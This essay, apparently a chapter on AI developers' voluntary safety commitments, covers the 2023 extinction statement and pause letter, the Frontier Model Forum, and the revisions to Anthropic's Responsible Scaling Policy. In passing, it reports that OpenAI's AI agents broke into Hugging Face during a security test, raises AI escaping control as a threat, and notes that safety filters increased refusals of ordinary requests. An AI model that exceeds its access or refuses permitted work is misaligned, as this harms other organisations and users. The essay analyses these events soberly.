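On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It is the industry's most famous warning, but it proposed no specific action. Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for the methods behind modern AI. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign.

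The statement was deliberately short so that people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. Once it was published, it was hard to claim that only outsiders took the danger seriously. It created some of the common knowledge that an accident creates, since every developer could see that its rivals' leaders had signed too. Developers learned that their rivals were willing to state the fear, but they still didn't know whether any of them would give up revenue because of it.

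The 2023 statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war helped to convey the scale of the danger, but both have already happened on a scale smaller than extinction, so governments could learn from Hiroshima and the 1918 influenza. Governments also run most of the institutions that deal with these risks, such as arms treaties and public health agencies. A company that signed the statement was in effect describing its own product as a danger of the same order, without saying who was responsible for reducing it.

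In an open letter two months earlier, another group had asked all AI laboratories to make a specific sacrifice by pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, organised the letter, which was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its best model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Musk, but Hassabis, Altman and Amodei did not.

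Nobody organised a pause. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and said in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but this was the company's own schedule. He also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Musk incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed the letter.

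Biologists observed the 1974 pause, but Boyer and Cohen, whose own technique was at issue, had signed the letter requesting it. Most signatories of the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause had no frontier model to stop training. With so little agreement among the companies concerned, the failure of the AI pause is weak evidence about what they would have done if their rivals had also offered to stop.

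### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' main joint institution. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Thomas notes that xAI was the only major American developer outside it. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying good safety practices, supporting research, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. Members' fees fund the Forum, which does not lobby.

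An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company that wants to join to show that its safety reviews could lead it to delay or suspend a model, and to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to society. These conditions go beyond the 2023 statement, but a company can meet them without ever delaying a model, as long as its procedures allow for delay.

The Frontier Model Forum has a small budget, with revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The founding companies and several philanthropists also financed a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, which has awarded more than $9 million in research grants. One grant supported a 322-question test on troubleshooting virus experiments.

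The Forum's most substantial achievement may be its information sharing. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models' safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and that the Forum planned to invite other frontier developers to take part. Since the exchanges are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much the companies share or whether they leave out anything embarrassing. A later brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguished this kind of sharing from incident reporting, which has a different purpose and needs its own rules.

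The members have also used the Forum to protect their business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that three of them were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Stopping this can also serve safety, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards.

In late 2026 the Forum was working on a common method for rating jailbreaks that might help someone carry out a cyberattack. Assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to find and to use. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invited comments until 21 December. Companies need such a scale to fix the worst problems first. Unlike INPO's grades, the scale does not rate the companies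 themselves.

| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Teams visit every US nuclear site | No inspection of members |
| Grading | Each site gets a grade, which other chief executives hear | No grades for companies |
| Sanctions | Pressure from other companies, with the NRC able to close a plant | No published penalties and no regulator behind it |
| Insurance | Better grades bring lower premiums | No link to insurance |
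| Annual revenue | $104.9 million (2021) | $3 million (2025) |

INPO's figure, from Intellispect's *Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, is about 35 times the Forum's, partly because INPO inspects dozens of physical sites. INPO also dealt with chief executives, whereas most of the Forum's six directors in 2025 were heads of policy or public affairs, who could not delay a model on their own authority.

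INPO took almost nine years to show that it could bring down a utility's management, and the Forum is only three years old. The Forum's members are also competitors, so they may break antitrust law if they agree to delay their products. This risk mattered less to utilities with local monopolies. Thomas argues that Congress should therefore make the Forum an official self-regulator with compulsory membership, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers under government supervision. FINRA has a budget of $1.3 billion and can ban a broker from the business.

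In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the government might soon agree on something similar. They had not done so by September, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were instead planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents and would certify outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were undecided. If it opens in early 2027 as planned, it will resemble INPO more than the Forum does.

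Expectation alone may not explain this plan. A Chinese account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), states that a recent incident made the matter more urgent. During a security test, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The companies had formed the Forum without any such incident, and gave it far less to do than the planned organization.

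### The case that the founders were sincere

One argument for trusting the founders is that they took up the risks of AI before they had products to promote. Legg called AI the greatest risk of the century three years before Google bought DeepMind. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Dario Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016. Caputo, who criticizes the companies' later behavior, thinks that creating unusual structures for the public benefit before they had products "suggests real seriousness".

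The founders also accepted terms that ordinary investors dislike. OpenAI's founders created a board that could dismiss the chief executive, which it later did. A company that only wanted good publicity could have written a mission statement and done nothing more. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, when hardly anyone outside the industry would have noticed.

We can't predict how the founders will behave from their sincerity alone, though. People who think AI is too dangerous to build don't usually start AI companies, and the people who start them tend to believe both that the danger is real and that they would handle it better than someone else. Each founder therefore sees a rival's victory as part of the danger, so enmity between them can come from fear as well as greed. That fear can make a sincere person race harder, as Altman's email to Musk illustrates.

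### The charge that the warnings serve the companies

Critics suspect that talk of catastrophe helps the companies in two ways. It advertises their products, because a system that could end the world sounds very powerful. It also lets the companies present themselves to governments as the responsible experts and help write rules that smaller competitors will struggle to follow. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, made the second charge in 2023.

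The companies' behaviour gives critics some support. In May 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful models. The next month, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its planned AI law. In 2019 OpenAI had at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of possible misuse, and some researchers called the decision a publicity stunt. Altman now describes that worry as "misplaced". 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted the planned standards authority would solve much, because companies and officials sometimes respond to fears about risk by creating another organisation.

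In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of using safety as a cover to form a "cartel". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the proposed standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the predictions of destruction irresponsible and unscientific. These critics have their own interests in the matter, since Cohere and Meta compete with the companies behind the plan and Nvidia sells more chips when developers do not slow down.

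The advertising theory explains the companies' warnings better than it explains everyone else's. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio does not run a frontier company. The Straits Times reports that two researchers who had left Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave similar warnings in September 2026. Warnings of extinction are also an odd way to advertise, because they can frighten customers and invite regulation, and a plaintiff could quote them in court after an accident as proof that the company knew of the danger.

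The regulation theory does not easily explain the lobbying, because a company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors should have welcomed the European law instead of trying to weaken it. Thomas adds that developers already spend billions on computing power for each frontier model, so the cost of complying with safety rules would hardly keep out a new rival. Gomez's worry about who writes the rules is harder to dismiss, because members of a standards body could favour their own methods or define a frontier model in a way that suits them.

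A warning can be both sincere and profitable, and Canadian chemical producers had similarly mixed motives for adopting Responsible Care. The motives matter most when they conflict. Publishing a statement serves a worried company and a cynical one equally well, so outsiders can't use it to distinguish them, but they could if a company gave up a product launch.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a different criticism, which doesn't assume that anyone is insincere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. A new capability does little until companies build products around it and people learn to use them and reorganise their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to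 redesign the buildings and the work done in them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

If they are right, society will usually have time to notice problems and correct them. They therefore prefer resilience to restrictions on who may build powerful models. Resilience here means measures that limit damage whatever its source. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would put more effort into email filters and less into making the model refuse. They also warn that confining AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

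In an earlier essay they argued that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and engineers can calculate some risks from well-tested theories. Forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases to count and no theory that yields the odds, so they rely on personal judgement. A good record on ordinary questions does not prove that a forecaster is accurate about an event with no precedent. The surveys in which a few words of explanation doubled the median answer support the essay's argument.

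Their opponents can accept that the numbers are unreliable without concluding that the risk is small, because nobody can show that the odds are negligible without calculating them. A government could calculate a reliable frequency only after disasters had occurred, so waiting for one means waiting for those disasters. Developers can also act on a narrower forecast, such as one that links a score on a virology test to the risk of an epidemic, without knowing the probability of extinction.

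The argument about slow adoption is strong for harms that depend on many people using AI, such as mass unemployment. It is weaker for a single user who makes a pathogen, or an AI system that escapes control inside the company that built it. OpenAI's agents did not need wide adoption to break into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the break-in was a security failure that better security can address, and that people discovered it and responded.

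They also doubt that competition always reduces safety, since customers and regulators can punish a careless company. Self-driving cars are an example. Uber sold its self-driving unit two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, after a car dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Waymo, which was more cautious, outlasted both. But in each case people were hurt first, and the harm was small enough for others to learn from.

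## How safety frameworks turned forecasts into commitments, and how the commitments changed

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the earliest of the safety frameworks (Anthropic, 2023). Scaling here means making models more capable. Uber and General Motors gave up on self-driving cars after the cars had hurt people, whereas Anthropic tried to decide in advance what it would do about a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. The policy consists largely of if-then commitments, and the part about biological weapons shows how one works.

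### From a forecast to a pause

Anthropic began by forecasting that a future model might help terrorists or other non-state attackers cause a catastrophe. By catastrophe it meant an event that killed thousands of people or did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that would not have happened without the model. The company judged that Claude 2, its best model at the time, did not pose this risk, but that the next generation might.

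Anthropic then turned the forecast into a capability threshold. A model would cross the threshold if access to it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophic attack, compared with an attacker having only search engines and textbooks. A model that sometimes gave information missing from search engines, but too unreliably to be useful, stayed below the threshold. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic based its AI safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which resemble the containment levels that biologists agreed on at Asilomar. The highest biosafety levels cover specific microbes that already exist, but Anthropic was writing rules for systems that nobody had built.

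To find out whether a model had reached the threshold, testers could start with simple tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and move on to harder ones only if the model did well. They had to measure what the model knew even if it normally refused to answer, because someone who stole it could almost certainly remove the refusals for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training it. They had to repeat the tests every three months and whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power.

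Anthropic designed the tests to raise the alarm with a sixfold margin. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should raise the alarm at 100. A model that narrowly avoids the alarm at 99 units can grow only fourfold, to 396, before the next test, which should catch it well short of 600.

The required safeguards covered theft and misuse. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. It could release the model only after leading experts had spent dozens of hours trying and failing to get dangerous help from it. It also had to run automated filters on users' requests and the model's answers.

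Anthropic promised to stop training if a test triggered a warning before the required security measures were in place. Staff would then check whether the test had been too sensitive. If it had, they could write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the security measures were ready. If the model had already passed it, the company would lock down the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its leaders would consider deleting them.

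Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Existing customers would keep the models they already had, so a pause would threaten future revenue more than current revenue.

### The threshold as an alarm

When Carlyle Michelson's analysis of misleading water levels reached a manufacturer and a regulator in 1977, neither had promised any particular response to such a warning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) specified in advance what the company would do if a warning came. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

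Anthropic also meant the threshold to prompt action outside the company. Looking back, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected the crossing of a threshold to be an important moment for the whole industry. The company would add the safeguards itself, then use its test results to urge other developers and governments to act. It already suspected that some later safeguards would be too difficult for one company, but hoped that by the time models needed them, the world would "clearly see the dangers" and governments would help.

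This plan was meant to produce several of an accident's effects without the accident. The test result would serve as proof, engineers would learn what to do from the list of safeguards, and everyone would hear the same news at once through the announcement. The plan could work only if a positive result was clear enough to convince people outside Anthropic, including some who would lose money if they accepted it.

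### Nine versions in less than three years

Anthropic always expected to revise the policy, and its board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The table lists every version up to July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a broader case that a model is far enough from a threshold; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
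| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaces the unilateral pause with company plans, industry recommendations, public goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for AI research; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
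| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for AI research again; lets Anthropic show fully unredacted risk reports to fewer staff |

Anthropic kept its central promise through the first three revisions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP). The October 2024 and May 2025 versions (Anthropic, 2024, 2025) both call the RSP a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

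The detailed requirements loosened, however. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy updates page to several small lapses in the first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and running others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Version 2.0 then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It also removed the sixfold margin, because nobody could calculate such a margin with confidence. These were reasonable corrections to rules that Anthropic had written with little experience, but they left outsiders with fewer exact requirements to check.

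The change in version 2.2 is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that an attacker was more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model than by stealing one. That argument may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first had to meet the standard. An outsider can't easily tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or making its task easier.

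### What version 3.0 replaced the pause with

Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026, Anthropic instead listed what it planned to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thought every developer should do. It wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

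For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons, Anthropic's plans for itself nearly matched its recommendations for the industry. It planned to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expected that to be enough to meet its industry recommendation. The plans and recommendations differed for models that could help expert teams produce new kinds of weapons. Anthropic recommended that every developer be able to argue strongly that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past its safeguards or steal its models. But Anthropic promised only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, study the most worrying routes to an attack, and send its advice to policymakers.

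Two kinds of document now serve much of the purpose that the pause used to serve. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals. Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress on these goals, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. One goal was for the company to become better at finding ways around its own biological safeguards than all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal required research and money, but it did not require Anthropic to delay a model.

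The other document is a risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It must describe the dangers of Anthropic's models, the company's safeguards, and any gap between those safeguards and what the company recommends for the industry. Outside experts must review a report on the most capable models if it leaves out so much that the public cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers can criticise Anthropic publicly, but its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, still decide whether to go ahead.

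Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies them only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

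Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In the simple model of restraint, even a worried firm keeps going in such a race, which is also where a binding promise would matter most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not promised to.

### Why the alarm persuaded so few people

One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that its tests often produced unclear results, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

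Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure that a model had crossed the threshold that required them. This uncertainty was enough reason for the company to act, but it was a weak basis for asking competitors and governments to act. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups stopped cooperating when they did not know where the danger began, and the tests had left the AI industry similarly unsure.

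Anthropic set its thresholds to be reached before a model became dangerous, so that there would be time to respond. But the earlier a threshold is reached, the less evidence of danger there is to show a sceptic, and better tests would only partly solve this problem. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, later said it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risks, yet late enough for campaigners to have a realistic chance of winning action worldwide.

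Anthropic's second reason was the political climate. Governments had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and discussion of safety had gained little ground at the federal level in the United States. The company concluded that government action would not happen "organically" as models crossed thresholds. Some critics replied that developers help create the political climate. They argued that if competition was forcing Anthropic to drop a safety promise, it should have been telling the public so as loudly as it could and asking for a pause that bound everyone.

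Anthropic's third reason was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It pointed to RAND's top standard for protecting models from theft, which is designed to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers this standard impossible to meet at present, and unlikely to be met without help from national security agencies. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested no single company could slow down without regulation.

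Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic had to pause if it could not build a required safeguard, so an impossible safeguard would have meant a long pause rather than an unworkable policy. This third reason therefore supported changing the policy only if Anthropic was unwilling to accept that pause. Anthropic said openly that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its forecast of how competitors would behave thus led it to withdraw a promise that it had based on a different forecast.

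Anthropic could have formally kept its commitment to pause by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. It considered this but decided that doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy. An openly weaker commitment is more useful to outsiders than one that sounds strong but is loosely defined, because they can at least see what the company no longer promises.

### Escape clauses

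An escape clause lets a developer relax a commitment when competitors do not observe a similar one. Anthropic's first RSP had only a narrow one. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Under a footnote, it could not count other companies' models towards the existing level of risk, because dangerous models elsewhere did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

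A footnote in version 2.0 went further. It allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own models would then add little to the overall risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge that risk and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

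In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It warns that its own adoption of these safeguards may depend on what others do. A year later, Anthropic made a similar distinction between what it would do alone and what it recommended for the industry.

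Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, takes competitors into account less directly. Meta promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack and the company cannot reduce the risk enough. A model does not uniquely enable an attack if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, so a competitor's careless release could allow Meta to continue developing a model it would otherwise have to stop. Anthropic's 2023 footnote ruled out this argument.

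| Framework | Response to a dangerous capability | If competitors take less care |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause until safeguards are ready | Loosen only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Do not train or deploy without safeguards | May lower safeguards, while admitting the risk and pressing for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Apply stronger security and limits on use | May decline to adopt some safeguards |
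| Meta, February 2025 | Withhold the model, or stop developing it in the worst cases | A model that adds nothing unique may avoid the strictest limit |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Have safeguards before release, and during development in the worst cases | May adjust requirements but must stay more protective |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Follow company plans and publish risk reports | No promise to delay in a close race |

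All the later clauses assume that one more dangerous model adds little risk when others already exist. That is often true for a single company, and it can also be true for each of the others, as it was for the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games.

OpenAI's condition limits the damage somewhat, because two developers that each insist on being more careful than the other cannot drive each other's standards down. But a third developer with no such rule could lead both to lower their standards almost to its own.

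An escape clause may still be better than an unconditional promise. A company that expects to be the only one to stop may refuse to promise anything, or promise and then withdraw. A conditional promise can also encourage competitors to adopt good safeguards, because they get something in return. But this only works if companies can see what the others are doing, and most evidence about safeguards is confidential.

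### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

The rewrite started an argument about what the original policy had meant. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, had worked with the evaluation organisation METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In his account, the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause without regulation behind it was never a core goal.

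METR's 2023 introduction to the idea supports him. It suggested that a developer could continue if it believed others were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky also proposed escape clauses in his later writing on if-then commitments.

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy worked where its requirements were demanding but achievable. Making models resistant to users seeking help with weapons took work from teams across Anthropic that had other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy. He thinks the requirements at the next level discouraged this kind of work because they seemed out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within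 two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves that quickly without the equivalent of a pause, possibly for years. Staff could gamble on unlikely solutions, or make small improvements and hope the deadline came late. He also worries that employees who find a rule unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected to how Anthropic had presented the policy. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found consistent. Habryka argued that if the commitment had always depended on other companies making similar ones, Anthropic could have said so directly in the policy.

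Other critics said that people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Some critics also pointed to financial interests, since Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and a company that never has to pause is worth more to its shareholders.

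The texts partly support both Habryka and Karnofsky. The 2023 policy plainly promises, in bold type, to pause, and it makes no exception for ordinary competition, so Habryka's reading was the natural one. By October 2024 the policy had an escape clause, as Karnofsky maintains, but the clause was in a footnote, and the document still opened by describing a public commitment. Anthropic could also change the policy at any time with its board's approval, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the RSP the way Odysseus's sailors kept him tied up when he asked to be released.

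The RSP achieved some of the aims that Karnofsky lists. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers later drew on them. But those aims concern safeguards and regulation. If a pause was never a core goal, the best-known AI safety framework was never mainly an attempt to secure the most demanding kind of restraint, even if some readers thought it was.

### Two outside assessments

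In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent, so every company could have improved considerably by copying the others.

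Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or named the capabilities that would make it stop development. The lack of numerical limits partly reflects the lack of an accident record from which to calculate them. The failure to name capabilities is harder to excuse, since a company can do that without knowing the exact odds of disaster. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company could score well and behave badly, or the reverse.

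The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts grades the developers. For the July 2025 edition, the panel graded them on 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. For the Summer 2026 edition, the panel found that four developers had weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

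The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and in November 2026 it published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself. Its choice of what to grade reflects those views. The finding about pause pledges is easier to trust than the letter grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a framework, and Anthropic's versions clearly support it.

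### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecasting

The threshold for automating AI research has been the hardest to define. A model would meet Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities were improving at twice their normal rate, automation was plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seemed likely to speed up further. Twice the normal rate means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would instead grow about 81-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026.

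Version 3.4 allows the company to act on a doubling that it observes or expects. This matters because, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, by the time tests show that progress has accelerated, the research responsible has already happened. On 10 November 2026, according to Zinner, Anthropic stated in a filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

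Outside experts had already been arguing about whether earlier models crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, concluded from the same evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that they probably had.

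This was the kind of alarm the RSP's designers had wanted, based on a forecast and raised before any disaster. But it could not give other companies the shared certainty that an accident would have. Anthropic had kept some of its forecasts for future models out of METR's public assessment, partly because they might help competitors move faster. Outsiders learned that the company expected a dangerous acceleration but could not check most of its reasons.

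The alarm also had weaker consequences than it would have had under version 2.2, in which Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model this capable without safeguards that Karnofsky considered unachievable in the time available. Under version 3.4, Anthropic had to carry out its own plans for security and monitoring and submit heavily redacted risk reports to outside review. It would have to delay only if it was clearly ahead or all its competitors were careful. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

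Amodei wrote that month that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that developers needed to slow down. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 had left that step to Anthropic's judgement.

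## What developers gave up in 2026, before and after the first serious incident

In 2026, frontier developers made several sacrifices that no law required, including Anthropic's pause on new releases in November. Such steps are better evidence than the wording of a framework, because a company that delays a model gives something up. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Developers had taken some precautions before then based on a forecast, but they made most of the larger sacrifices afterwards.

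### Precautions before July 2026

As Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards without waiting to find out. Filters checked requests and answers for a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights, which makes it harder to steal such a large file unnoticed.

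Part of what Anthropic gave up was computing power. A prototype of the filters, which its researchers had described a few months earlier, added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run a model and made it refuse roughly 0.4 per cent more of users' ordinary requests. Anthropic later said the ASL-3 safeguards had come at a reasonable cost. It released Opus 4 on the day it announced them, so it lost no time to competitors. A forecast had persuaded a company to spend money on a precaution, but the expense was closer to a DNA company's screening costs than to the cost of delaying a release.

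Anthropic gave up more in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It offered Mythos only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems, and gave up sales to other customers. The restriction also brought publicity and closer ties with large customers, so its net cost is unclear. By November Anthropic was selling a newer model in two forms, which let it withhold certain uses of its best model instead of the whole model. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards, while approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

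OpenAI also acted before July, tightening its controls in June as its models approached the highest biological threshold in its framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. As far as outsiders know, neither company had yet stopped training a model for safety reasons.

### The attack on Hugging Face

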